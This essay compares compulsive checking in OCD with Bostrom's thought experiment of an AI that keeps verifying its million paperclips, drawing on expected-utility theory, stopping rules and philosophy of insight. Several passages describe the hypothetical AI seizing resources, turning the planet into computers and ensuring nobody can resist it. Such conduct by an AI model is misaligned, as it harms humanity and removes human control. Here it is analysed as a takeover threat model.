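# Pathological doubt and rational residual doubt: where the comparison between obsessive-compulsive checking and AI verification fails

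## What is being compared, and what is the argument against the comparison?

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is a mental disorder in which people feel driven to repeat certain acts, often checking. For example, a person locks the front door, tries the handle, walks to the car, and goes back to try the handle again. By the tenth time, they are late for work and still feel the urge to go back.

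In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines much cleverer than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that keeps checking its work. Its only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making and counting them, it counts them again, because it may have hallucinated the paperclips or may have false memories of making them. It is hard to say when it would stop.

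In both stories, a check is an action meant to find out whether an earlier task is complete. Both checkers already have good evidence that it is, and both carry on. If the likeness goes deeper than that, the people who design machines might learn something from psychiatry, because clinicians have long studied why some people keep checking. A fairly natural objection is that many people with OCD say they know the door is locked and go back because of how they feel, whereas the AI has no such feeling and may be right, given its goal, to count again.

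### The million paperclips

Bostrom starts with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and so has a use for all the matter and energy it can reach. He then limits the goal to making at least a million, and argues that the AI might still not stop after building a factory and making them. A sensible agent fits its probabilities to its evidence, and because the evidence of its senses is never perfect, it never puts the probability of having failed at exactly zero. Making one more paperclip lowers that probability very slightly, and the AI gives up nothing it cares about by doing so.

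Asking for exactly one million paperclips removes that incentive, because a surplus paperclip would now spoil the result. The doubt remains, though. The AI can recount the paperclips, inspect each one repeatedly against the design specification, and build more and more computing hardware to work out whether it has failed in some obscure way it overlooked. The hardware is the danger, because the AI could turn the planet into computers to count the paperclips better. Bostrom calls the general pattern "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI converts large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and destroys humanity's prospects in the process.

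Loosening the target does not obviously help. Even if anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips will do, the AI still cannot be certain that its total is in that range. The designers could also have it accept the first plan it finds that has at least a 95% chance of success. It might then settle on one ordinary factory, but the first plan it finds might instead be the one that maximizes the probability of success, since that plan also meets the 95% threshold.

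Short retellings tend to make the argument sound stronger than it is. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives a one-sentence version with ten paperclips, in which trying to become more certain is always worth more to the agent than stopping. Bostrom writes that the AI would "quite possibly always" expect more from continuing, and he makes an exception for an AI with a special kind of motivation or with a goal that penalises large effects on the world. The argument also holds only if continued checking uses up little or nothing that the AI values.

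A contributor to an online forum on effective altruism later named this the "over-verification problem". Human beings, the contributor remarks, do not behave this way "outside of insane asylums", partly because they have many aims, and endless verification of one would use up time and resources that the others need. (The same post goes on to suggest goals with a time limit as a way out.)

### Obsessions and compulsions

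The remark about asylums treats compulsive checking as rare and extreme. *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a public guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, defines an obsession as a repeated thought, urge or mental image that is intrusive and unwanted and makes most people anxious, such as a fear of germs or of having forgotten something. It defines a compulsion as a repetitive behaviour that a person feels an urge to perform, often in response to an obsession. Its examples of common compulsions include checking that the door is locked or the oven is off.

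Everyone double-checks sometimes, but according to NIMH, people with OCD generally cannot control their obsessions or compulsions, even when they know them to be excessive, and spend more than an hour a day on them. They get no pleasure from the compulsions, though they may get temporary relief from anxiety, and they have significant problems in daily life as a result. Pathological doubt here means doubt, or an urge to act as if in doubt, that persists out of proportion to the evidence and causes distress or impairment. The definition includes the urge because part of the dispute is whether compulsive checkers doubt at all.

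*Obsessive-compulsive disorder in the World Mental Health surveys* (Stein, Ruscio and colleagues, 2025) analyses interviews with 26,136 adults in their homes in ten countries. It estimates that 4.1% of adults have had OCD at some time in their lives and 3.0% within the past year. Of the past year's cases, 47.0% were mild, 27.5% very mild and 2.7% severe. Fewer than one in five respondents with OCD had received any mental health treatment in that year. These figures cover every form of OCD, not just compulsive checking, and a household survey will miss anyone living in a hospital.

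That is a problem for the forum contributor's explanation as well as for the remark. Most people may well stop checking because they have other things to do. But that cannot be the full explanation, since the person who is late for work also has other things to do and still goes back to the door.

### Expected utility

Bostrom's AI needs a different vocabulary, which comes from decision theory. Probability here usually means degree of belief: an event is probable for an agent to the extent that the agent is confident of it. Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability given that act. In symbols,

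EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over every outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected-utility agent is one that picks the act for which this number is highest.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free, the walker would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella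 would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how much the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as which it prefers.

In the paperclip example, if success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and the AI cares about nothing else, the expected utility of any plan is its probability of success. If recounting and correcting any errors raises that probability by one part in a billion, an expected-utility agent will recount rather than halt. The formula includes no level of confidence that counts as high enough to stop. The small probability of failure that remains after good evidence of success is residual doubt, and it gives this agent a reason to act as long as the expected benefit of acting outweighs any expected loss.

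Expected utility theory is mainly a theory of how people should choose. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), acknowledges at the start that typical people do not conform to it. The comparison therefore sets a clinical description of real people beside an idealised agent, so some of the differences between them would exist between any real creature and any ideal one.

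### The argument against the comparison

Warnings against reading human psychology into machines are common in this debate, but they support different conclusions. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that stories of AI takeover project a human, and specifically male, lust for power onto intelligence as such. Pinker thinks that natural selection gave some people that drive and that a clever machine need not have it, so he sees the difference between people and machines as a reason for calm. In the comments, one reader objects that pursuing a single narrow objective with no regard for anything else would be psychotic in a person, and that no sensible designer would build a mind like that. Another reader answers that human minds are messy because evolution made them, whereas a mind written from scratch could have a single utility function, so human sanity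 is no guide to what a machine will do.

The objection to comparing compulsive checkers with Bostrom's AI is a narrower relative of these. It has four premises:

1. People who check compulsively often know that all is well.
2. They check because of a feeling.
3. An expected-utility agent checks because the check has positive expected value, net of its cost.
4. An expected-utility agent has no such feeling.

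Therefore the human case tells us nothing about the machine.

Each premise needs its own sort of evidence. One premise is that compulsive checkers often know all is well. NIMH's guide does not establish this. It says that people with OCD cannot stop their compulsions "even when they know they're excessive", but someone can think a tenth trip to the door excessive and still be unsure about the lock. According to NAMI-NYC Metro, a patient organisation in New York, people know that their obsessive thoughts are irrational but fear that the thoughts might somehow be true. Better evidence would come from clinical ratings of insight, meaning how far a person recognises that the beliefs behind an obsession are untrue or unlikely. Experiments that record both how sure people are and what they then do would be better still. Because the premise includes the word "often", it does not cover people who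 really believe that the door may be open.

The second premise, that a feeling drives the checking, gets some support from the relief many people report after a compulsion. But relief after an act is weak evidence about what caused it. Someone might return to the door out of habit, with anxiety present but not causing the check. Or they might be driven by a sense that the job is unfinished, which might have little to do with fear. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary one factor while holding the others constant.

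An expected-utility agent checks when checking has positive expected value, almost by definition. The open questions are how often a further check has positive expected value, which is a matter of arithmetic, and whether a given machine is an expected-utility agent at all. Some philosophers, as the entry on rival theories reports, think an agent should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, and a machine built on that rule might not share the paperclip AI's difficulty. The contrast with people also needs support. If someone with OCD really does assign a high probability to the door being open, or a terrible disutility to a burglary, their tenth check might also have positive expected value given their own probabilities and utilities.

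The premise that the machine has no such feeling does not follow from the theory, although it looks the safest of the four. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the classic utilitarians, understood utility as pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat it as a measure of preference, and on one view a utility function is just a convenient way to represent an agent's preferences and corresponds to nothing inside the agent. Calling something an expected-utility agent in that sense leaves open whether it feels anything. Evidence has to come from how particular machines work. For example, in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) got simple programs that learn from rewards to check repeatedly by giving them a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, while a penalty for low certainty made them check less. Such results bear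 on whether something in a machine can function as an urge, felt or not, and the premise as stated does not rule this out.

### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

If all four premises are true, it follows fairly directly that the causes differ, since the person rechecks the door because of a feeling and the AI rechecks its paperclips after a calculation. The argument's stated conclusion is much stronger. It is that we can learn nothing about the machine from the human case, including how to design a system of motivation that comes to rest when a task is done. To reach that conclusion from the difference in causes, one must assume that a failure in one system is instructive about another only if both failures have the same cause.

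This assumption is false in some cases. One bath overflows because hair has blocked the overflow drain, and another because the builder never fitted one. A plumber would fix them differently, but both show that a tap keeps running when the bath is full, so something else has to deal with the water.

The assumption does work well enough in some cases. Suppose one car fails to stop because its brakes have failed, and another because its driver doesn't want to stop. We can't learn anything about the second car's driver by examining the first car's brakes. A defender of the objection can say that OCD is like the brake failure. Compulsions are typically ego-dystonic, meaning that the person experiences them as unwanted and at odds with their own judgement and aims. They want to stop but cannot. The paperclip AI has no wish to stop counting, so on this view nothing in it has broken.

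How much a designer of AI verification can learn from OCD depends on what causes the repeated checking. If people ordinarily stop checking because some process ends the activity once a task feels complete, and that process fails in OCD, then the designer has a reason to ask what could do the same job in a machine. If the cause is only excess anxiety, the designer of a machine without anxiety has much less to learn from OCD.

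## When is one more check worth making?

An expected-utility agent checks when it expects the result to be worth more than the time and other resources the check uses. How often that happens depends on a few numbers, and checking a front door is a simple example of how they combine.

### The rule for one more check

Suppose someone thinks they have locked the door and is standing by the car. Let p be their residual doubt, the probability that the door is unlocked. Let L be the average loss from leaving it unlocked, including the many days when no burglar comes. Going back to try the handle takes c in time and bother. If the door is unlocked, the check reveals this with probability d, and they lock it and avoid the loss. The check never gives a false alarm.

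Someone who drives off straight away has an expected loss of p × L. Someone who goes back first pays c for certain, and still loses L if the door is open and the check misses it, which has a probability of p × (1 − d). Their expected loss is c + p(1 − d)L. Going back is therefore better when

p × d × L > c.

The left-hand side is the value of the check, meaning the expected gain from what it may reveal, before subtracting its cost.

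If the door passes, there is less to worry about than before. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new doubt. An open door passes with probability 1 − d and a locked door always passes, so after a clear check

p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose the doubt starts at 0.01, a check catches nine open doors in ten, leaving the door open means a loss of 10,000, and each trip back means a loss of 1. The first check is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 90, which easily justifies the trip. If the door passes, the doubt falls to about 0.00101 and a second check is worth about 9.1. If it passes again, a third check would be worth only about 0.91, less than the loss of 1 from another trip. The agent therefore stops after two checks, with about one chance in 10,000 that the door is open.

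Now make the loss a thousand times larger. The agent makes three more checks and stops after five.

| Check | Doubt beforehand | Value if L = 10,000 | Value if L = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 90 | 90,000 |
| 2 | 0.00101 | 9.1 | 9,100 |
| 3 | 0.000101 | 0.91 | 910 |
| 4 | 0.0000101 | 0.091 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.00000101 | 0.0091 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 0.000000101 | 0.00091 | 0.91 |

If the next check is not worth making on its own, several further checks together are not worth making either. Each check that finds no problem lowers the doubt, so each later check is worth less than the one before it.

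Each clear check here cuts the doubt about tenfold, so the stakes have to rise tenfold to justify one more. When p is small, the number of worthwhile checks is roughly

log(pdL / c) / log(1 / (1 − d)),

rounded up. The number grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. A poorer check leads to more checking, since each clear result is less reassuring. If the check caught only half of all open doors, the agent would make six checks at the lower stakes and sixteen at the higher. But with the original check, a tenth trip to the door is worth about 0.00000009, and L would have to exceed a hundred billion to justify it.

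Starting with more doubt makes little difference to when an agent stops checking. If the loss is 10,000, even someone who thinks there is a 50% chance they left the door unlocked stops after four clear checks. An agent never stops if c is zero, because the next check is then worth making as long as its value is above zero, and it always is. Unlimited stakes have the same effect, because the stopping point depends on the ratio of L to c.

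This reasoning assumes that the agent learns from each check and that the door stays locked. If the agent forgot each result, or gave it no weight, p would stay at 0.01 and every check would be worth 90. The agent would then keep checking forever, because each check would seem worth more than the 1 it uses up. If a toddler can open the door from inside, the doubt grows again after each check, and an occasional look may be worthwhile for as long as the toddler lives there. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* includes problems of this second kind, such as monitoring heart patients for a change in pulse, but they are closer to continuous monitoring than to checking whether a task is finished.

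### Stopping rules in statistics

Real checks do give false alarms, and the general theory of when to stop gathering evidence allows for them. That theory began with Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, an experimenter using Wald's test calculates how many times more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. The experimenter stops once that ratio passes an upper or lower limit, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

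Where to set the limits depends on how much is lost by making mistakes and by making observations. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied an agent who can at each stage either stop and act or accept a loss to get more information, and who also loses something by acting wrongly. The usual version of the problem assumes that the agent knows how reliable the observations are and how much is lost by making each one, and that the observations' errors are independent given the truth.

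The answers tend to be small numbers. Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, imagines a scientist deciding whether to believe a proposition. Each piece of evidence is equally burdensome to collect and has the same chance of pointing the wrong way. If the scientist starts out neutral, the best policy is to keep collecting until one side leads by a certain number of pieces. When a wrong conclusion is at most thirteen times as bad as collecting one piece of evidence, the scientist should collect one at most. When it is a hundred times as bad, the required lead is never more than four, however reliable the evidence is. For evidence that is right nine times in ten, Heesen's formula gives a required lead of two when a mistake is a hundred times as bad as making an observation, and seven when it is a million times as bad. So the slow growth in the door example does not depend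 on the check being free of false alarms.

Proofreading is a closer match to the paperclip factory. An exercise in *Optimal Stopping and Applications* assigns a fixed cost to each reading of a manuscript, a chance of catching each remaining misprint, and a cost to each misprint that reaches the printer. The value of the next reading is the expected number of remaining misprints, times the chance of catching each one, times the cost of missing it. This is the formula for the door, with an expected number of errors in place of p. An AI inspecting a million paperclips against a specification has much the same job, but without a proofreader's eventual desire to stop.

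### Why free evidence never hurts, on paper

If a check is free, making it before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note, in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why probabilities based on more evidence are a better guide to action. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces forerunners of the proof to an unpublished manuscript by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

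The walker with the umbrella shows how the proof works. With a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it had 4. If the walker can first get a free and perfect forecast, they will take the umbrella when it predicts rain and get 5, and leave it when it predicts dry weather and get 10. The expected utility of waiting for the forecast is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, compared with at most 5 without it.

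Without the evidence, the agent has to choose one act for all possible results, so the best it can do is choose the act with the highest average value. If it sees the evidence first, it can choose the best act for each result, and its average can't be lower. The two averages are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result, and in that case the evidence is worth nothing.

Good also counted consulting one's own records as an observation, which is worth making "provided that the cost is negligible". So a machine that searches its memory for signs of a miscount is making a check like any other.

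The theorem has more conditions than appear in its slogan. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" excludes every kind of cost, including time and "the opportunity cost of constant dithering". In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms identifies further assumptions hidden in the proof, including that looking does not change what the agent is looking at. As an example of a check that violates this assumption, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it still works.

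The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to process the evidence correctly and then choose well. In Skyrms's example, a prisoner firmly believes that their captor is about to put a worm in their brain that will make them conclude the opposite of whatever they observe. This prisoner has good reason to refuse free information. Ahmed and Salow mention more familiar ways for the theorem to fail, such as forgetfulness, wishful thinking and stubbornness.

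The result holds even if the senses never make anything certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that only shifts an agent's probabilities, so a glimpse of the bolt in poor light is still worth having if it takes no time or effort.

People still disagree about how widely the theorem applies. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out for free who the villain is. Finding out would spoil the novel, so the reader should decline. According to what Wheeler calls Bayesian lore, supposed exceptions like this one involve a hidden cost of learning, and spoiling the novel does look like a cost.

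Ahmed and Salow give a harder case for the lore. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions, and can place the hand only to within one position either way. If it points at 53, they learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the glance makes an even number more likely when the true position is odd. In the same way, it makes an odd number more likely when the true position is even. Anyone offered bets on odd or even at slightly bad odds would turn them down before looking and take the losing one afterwards. Ahmed and Salow accept that there are ways to resist this description of what a glance teaches. The example also depends on a question whose answer changes with every step of the hand. Looking at a bolt normally makes the true answer more probable, so the theorem still gives sensible advice about checking doors.

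The most anyone should pay for evidence is what it would be worth to them if it were free. The engineer Ronald Howard worked this out in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard imagines a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the two are independent. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to the company's expected profit. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit, because the company could then bid just below its rival whenever it expected to profit from doing so. The value of a fact depends on what one can do with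 it, and the size of the uncertainty is a poor guide to that value.

No check can be worth more than perfect information, so the value of perfect information limits how much effort a check can justify. For the front door, with L at 10,000, that value is p × L = 100 before any checks, and the first check captures 90 of it. After two clear checks, perfect information about the door is worth about 1.

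### Errors that every look shares

The door example assumed that each check has a fresh chance of catching a failure, but often it doesn't. Suppose the agent checks by looking at the bolt, and the bolt has slid across but the socket in the frame has rotted away. The door will look locked every time. This is a common-cause error, which would mislead every check of the same kind. Similarly, a false memory can mislead the agent each time it remembers, and false input to a sensor can make every reading wrong.

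Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a rotten socket has left the door open in a way no look can detect. The first few looks reduce the doubt almost exactly as before. After four clear looks, the remaining doubt is about two in a million, half of it ordinary doubt and half from the rotten socket. Further looks can remove only the ordinary half, so the doubt is about one in a million after twenty looks and about the same after twenty thousand.

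With L at 10,000, that leaves an expected loss of 0.01, which the agent can ignore. With L at ten million, it leaves about 10. A sixth look is worth only 0.91, but a different kind of check, such as pushing hard on the door, would be worth about 9 if it caught nine rotten sockets in ten. The agent should spend up to that much on it, and doing so isn't neurotic. A company that suspects its accounts brings in an outside auditor partly because the auditor did not make the original mistakes.

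The same reasoning leads Bostrom's AI to build new instruments instead of recounting. If its camera registers two overlapping paperclips as one, it will probably do so on every count. The AI does better to weigh the paperclips, and then perhaps to build a second camera that works on a different principle. Each new instrument reduces the class of errors that would affect all of them. Soon the most likely remaining sources of error are those the instruments share, such as the AI's memory, its understanding of what counts as a paperclip, and the program that interprets the readings. To test those, the AI needs separate records and separately designed reasoning, which means more hardware. It can do all this without becoming more anxious or less reasonable than the company with the auditor.

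Howard's ceiling still applies. With a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and ten million at stake, no instrument is worth more than 10, however good it is. But this doesn't limit checking in Bostrom's story, because the AI places no value on the metal, energy and land that go into an instrument, so it gives up nothing by using them.

Good's theorem covers an agent that knows roughly how unreliable its senses are, but not one that suspects its own reasoning, because the proof assumes that the agent will handle new evidence correctly. An AI that wonders whether it has hallucinated a million paperclips may be doubting either its senses or its reasoning. If its reasoning might be at fault, using that same reasoning to interpret another result could make matters worse, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

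### Does continuing always beat halting?

Bostrom claimed that the AI would "quite possibly always" expect more from continuing than from halting. The formula gives the same result for an AI whose checks have no downside for it, as long as some check could still reveal a failure that the AI could fix. Bostrom included the condition about downsides in an earlier version of the argument, about 32 paperclips, in which the agent might acquire resources without limit if doing so had no relevant downside for it.

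Even then, repeating a single check is not enough. Once the only errors left are ones that the check cannot detect, d is zero and so is the value of checking again. The AI is then indifferent between another identical recount and halting, and only a new kind of check would give it a reason to continue. So the argument depends on the AI always having another instrument to build, or another line of reasoning to try, that might catch something the rest would miss. That is plausible for a very capable machine with a planet's resources, but it is an assumption about the world and does not follow from the doubt never reaching zero.

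Risk is a more serious omission. A check can damage the thing it is supposed to protect, as Costello found with the match. Let r be the chance that a check ruins a success beyond repair, for example by mangling a paperclip that the AI can no longer replace. If the AI cares only about success, a check gains it about p × d × L and loses it about r × L. The stakes appear on both sides and cancel, so the check is worth making only if

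p × d > r.

Making success more important no longer justifies endless checking. If the starting doubt and the nine-in-ten check are the same as in the door example, and each check carries a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin, the agent stops after seven clear checks, even if success is the only thing it values.

New instruments have to pass this test too. If the chance of a remaining error is one in a million and an instrument would catch nine in ten such errors, the AI should build it only if the chance that building it ruins the result is below nine in ten million. Turning a planet into computers is very unlikely to be that safe. People would probably object, and some might attack the paperclips. An AI that expands and rewrites itself might also introduce a mistake into its own goal.

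But halting is risky too, because a machine that has switched itself off can't stop anyone from stealing a paperclip. The AI might also lock the paperclips in a vault and build far away, or make sure beforehand that nobody can resist. Whether it expects more from continuing then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and there is no general reason why it should always be the doubt. Bostrom's "quite possibly" seems about right for an AI that loses nothing by continuing, but "always" goes too far for one whose actions can backfire.

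The motive to keep checking is also very weak. By Howard's ceiling, all future checks together cannot be worth more than the remaining doubt times the stakes. If the doubt is one in a million, an AI that valued leaving the planet alone even slightly more than a millionth as much as it valued the paperclips would prefer to leave it alone. This is reassuring only if the AI places some value on leaving the planet alone, and in Bostrom's story it places none.

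Some philosophers would avoid these comparisons by having the agent treat any probability below a certain threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in 100,000, and leaving rotten sockets aside, the agent at the door stops after four clear looks, whatever the stakes and even if looking takes no effort. This would prevent anyone from dictating what an agent does by describing some remote and terrible possibility. But any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and small probabilities add up. A landlord with a million doors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being open, should expect about one open door, but would ignore them all if the threshold were applied to each door separately. Defenders can answer that the landlord should apply the threshold to the whole set of doors. They then have to say which things belong in a set, and an AI could face the same question about the thousand ways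 its count might be wrong. With ordinary stakes the dispute hardly matters, because another check stops being worth the effort long before the agent's doubt gets that small.

An AI could also do great harm without checking forever. The number of worthwhile checks grows with the logarithm of the stakes, but the resources worth spending on a single check grow in direct proportion to the stakes. At a doubt of one in a million, an agent with ten million units of value at stake will spend up to 10 units on a perfect check, and an agent with ten trillion at stake will spend up to ten million. If the fifth check uses up the planet, an AI that stops after five checks is no safer than one that never stops.

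## Do compulsive checkers know that the door is locked?

The science writer David Adam has OCD and worries about catching HIV. After a scratch from a rusty nail, he may go back to the nail, wrap it in absorbent paper and look for drops of infected blood, even though he writes, "I know that I can't catch Aids in those situations." Steglich-Petersen and Varga quote the passage at length in *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder and Recalcitrant Emotion*.

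If Adam means this literally, at least one compulsive checker knows that all is well. The argument against comparing such people with Bostrom's AI works only if the same is true of many of them. It must also be true that someone who knows the door is locked has no reason to try the handle, while an AI that can't be certain of its count has a reason to recount.

### What insight ratings show

Clinicians who diagnose OCD with DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual of mental disorders, also rate the patient's insight. A patient with "good or fair" insight recognises that their OCD beliefs are definitely or probably false, or that they "may or may not be true". A patient with poor insight thinks the beliefs are probably true, and one with absent insight is completely convinced they are true. About 80% of people with OCD have relatively high insight, according to Steglich-Petersen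 and Varga, who take the estimate from Catapano and colleagues (2010) and Jacob, Larson and Storch (2014).

The 80% estimate covers every form of OCD, and the top grade of insight in DSM-5, "good or fair", includes people who differ in how sure they are. The estimate therefore doesn't show that 80% of compulsive checkers know the door is locked. One patient may be sure that it is locked, another may think it probably is, and another may have no idea. Someone with no idea might put the chance of an open door at 50%. At the lower stakes in the door example, where an open door means a loss of 10,000, a trip back would be worth 4,500 to this person and would cost them 1. So a clinician could correctly record "good or fair" insight for someone who has good reason to check.

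It is also unclear what the insight is about. Steglich-Petersen and Varga point out that DSM-5 does not define "OCD beliefs". The phrase might refer to the thought that this door is open, or to a general belief behind it, such as an inflated sense of responsibility for preventing harm. A patient could give up the thought about the door and keep the general belief. *Poor insight in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a study of 80 patients by Hood, Wilson and colleagues, treated conviction in one's beliefs as one of several dimensions of insight.

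A patient's answer may also depend on when someone asks. Patients usually talk to a clinician in an office, away from their front door. The philosopher Guido Melchior argues in *Knowing and Checking* that people trying to check something tend to think they do not know it. *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry*, a reply to the book, looks for the reason in the connection between checking and inquiry. If Melchior is right, a patient could honestly say "I know it's locked" at an appointment and "I'm not sure" an hour later in the driveway.

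The ratings do support the weaker claim that most people with OCD are not convinced that their fears are true. But a person can be unconvinced that the door is open without knowing that it is locked.

### Wanting more, or losing what one had

Philosophers have asked what state of mind would make sense of the tenth trip to the door. One answer is to take people like Adam at their word. Dennis Whitcomb (2010), quoted in Woodard's *Why Double-Check?*, says that carrying on with an inquiry after getting knowledge is like "continuing to eat after being nourished". Whitcomb was not writing about OCD, but his idea is easy enough to apply to it. On this view, checkers keep checking even though they already know that the door is locked, which is all they could learn by checking.

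This fits what many patients say, and it explains why the behaviour looks so pointless. But people with OCD get no pleasure from their compulsions, whereas someone who overeats at least enjoys the food. The comparison also assumes that the checker wants knowledge. If they want certainty, they don't have it yet, so it isn't strange that they keep checking.

*Checking Again* (Friedman, 2019) gives a different account. Someone turns off the stove after breakfast and, on the way out, glances at the dial to be safe. It is off, but they wonder whether the dial is broken, so they go back and feel the burner. It is cold, but they wonder whether their hand was close enough, so they ask a neighbour to look. Then they wonder whether the neighbour is trustworthy, and call a friend.

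Friedman describes this as a cycle. The person settles the question (the stove is off), starts to doubt the answer, reopens the question, checks, and settles it again with the same answer. While the question is open, they are suspending judgement, so they no longer believe the stove is off, but don't believe it is on either. Friedman argues for this on the grounds that inquiring into something involves wondering or being curious about it, and it makes little sense to say that you know who won an election but are curious who won. A traveller who has just packed a passport doesn't worry about where it is, but an hour later, leaving for the airport, they do. Their evidence may be the same, so the change must be in their attitude, and Whitcomb's comparison leaves that change out.

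Friedman can also explain what is wrong with checking repeatedly, even when every check brings new evidence. At some point the evidence becomes too good for suspended judgement to be reasonable. Someone who has just been chatting to Joe at a party can't step out of the room and reasonably suspend judgement about whether Joe is there. Friedman calls such circumstances "suspension-proof". A person in them can genuinely check again only by suspending judgement without justification. Friedman doesn't say how many checks it takes to reach this point, and allows that it may depend on the stakes.

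This limit, unlike the one in the door example, applies even to checks that take no time or effort. It does not contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem is about making better choices and Friedman's point is about which attitudes are justified. But it is hard to see how the limit could restrain an expected-utility agent. Such an agent can assign a probability of 0.001 to the stove being on and keep that probability while it walks to the kitchen to check. It need not open or close any question, so it can check without suspending judgement unreasonably. Friedman says the cycle could instead be described as a drop in confidence, but thinks this would capture the checker's state of mind less well.

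Friedman explicitly sets OCD aside, and there are good reasons to be careful about extending the account to it. Friedman does not count jiggling a lock out of habit as a genuine check. Some theories of OCD say that checkers quickly lose their memory of the last check, or their trust in it. If so, their evidence alternately improves and weakens, and it may never become suspension-proof. The biggest difficulty is that many people with OCD say they know the door is locked even as they go back to it. Friedman's account implies that anyone who is really checking has stopped believing the door is locked, so these people are either wrong about their own minds or not really checking.

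### Taylor's puzzle

*Discordant knowing* (Taylor, 2020) shows that, if compulsive checkers are right about their own minds, it is hard to say what an obsessive thought is.

Someone with good insight who keeps thinking that the door is unlocked may recognise that the thought is false, which Taylor calls world-directed insight. They may also recognise that it is irrational to keep having the thought, which is self-directed insight. The two are distinct, because a thought based on good reasons can be false and a baseless thought can happen to be true. Many people with OCD seem to have both kinds of insight, and the puzzle is to find a kind of mental state that allows for both.

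If compulsive checkers know that the door is locked, they cannot also believe that it is unlocked. That rules out what seems the natural explanation for their checking, an irrational belief that the door is unlocked. People do hold conflicting beliefs, but according to Steglich-Petersen and Varga, who set out the puzzle in detail, knowing something rules out believing the opposite.

The philosopher Robert Noggle noticed that obsessive thoughts differ from ordinary beliefs. Someone who believed that the house might burn down unless they flicked the light switch thirty times would presumably call an electrician, or at least warn the family, but people with OCD flick the switch. They also don't usually assert their obsessive thoughts, and evidence doesn't get rid of them. Noggle therefore suggests that the thoughts are "quasi-beliefs", which resemble beliefs but lack their usual connections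 to action, assertion and evidence. Taylor replies that a quasi-belief that the door is unlocked still involves some commitment to its being unlocked, so it conflicts with knowing that the door is locked, just as a belief would. Doubting whether the door is locked, or suspending judgement about it, also conflicts with that knowledge.

States that involve no such commitment have the opposite problem. Anyone can imagine winning the lottery while knowing that they haven't, but there is nothing irrational about imagining it. Tamar Gendler's "aliefs" seem closer to OCD but have the same problem. An alief is a disposition to think, feel and act in ways that go against what one believes, like that of a visitor who clings to the railing of a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon while believing that the walkway is safe. Gendler defines aliefs as neither rational nor irrational, so a person can't be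 right to think that theirs is irrational.

| What the obsessive thought might be | Can the person also know it is false? | Can it be irrational to have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | No | Yes |
| Quasi-belief | No | Probably |
| Doubt or suspended judgement | No | Yes |
| Alief | Yes | No |
| Imagining | Yes | No |

Taylor's own solution is that the thought is a question, "What if the door is unlocked?" A person can ask this without committing to an answer, so they can know that the door is locked and still ask it. This solution also explains the checking fairly well, because going to look is a normal way to answer a question.

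It is still unclear why the question should be irrational. Hubacher Haerle observes in *Is OCD Epistemically Irrational?* that going from "possibly the door is unlocked" to "what if it is?" is not a mistake, especially when a lot is at stake. Taylor accepts that a full theory of why such questions are often irrational is still needed. Without one, the solution explains half of the puzzle. Steglich-Petersen and Varga instead give up the assumption that both kinds of insight are about the same thing. They hold that the thought is false and the fear is irrational.

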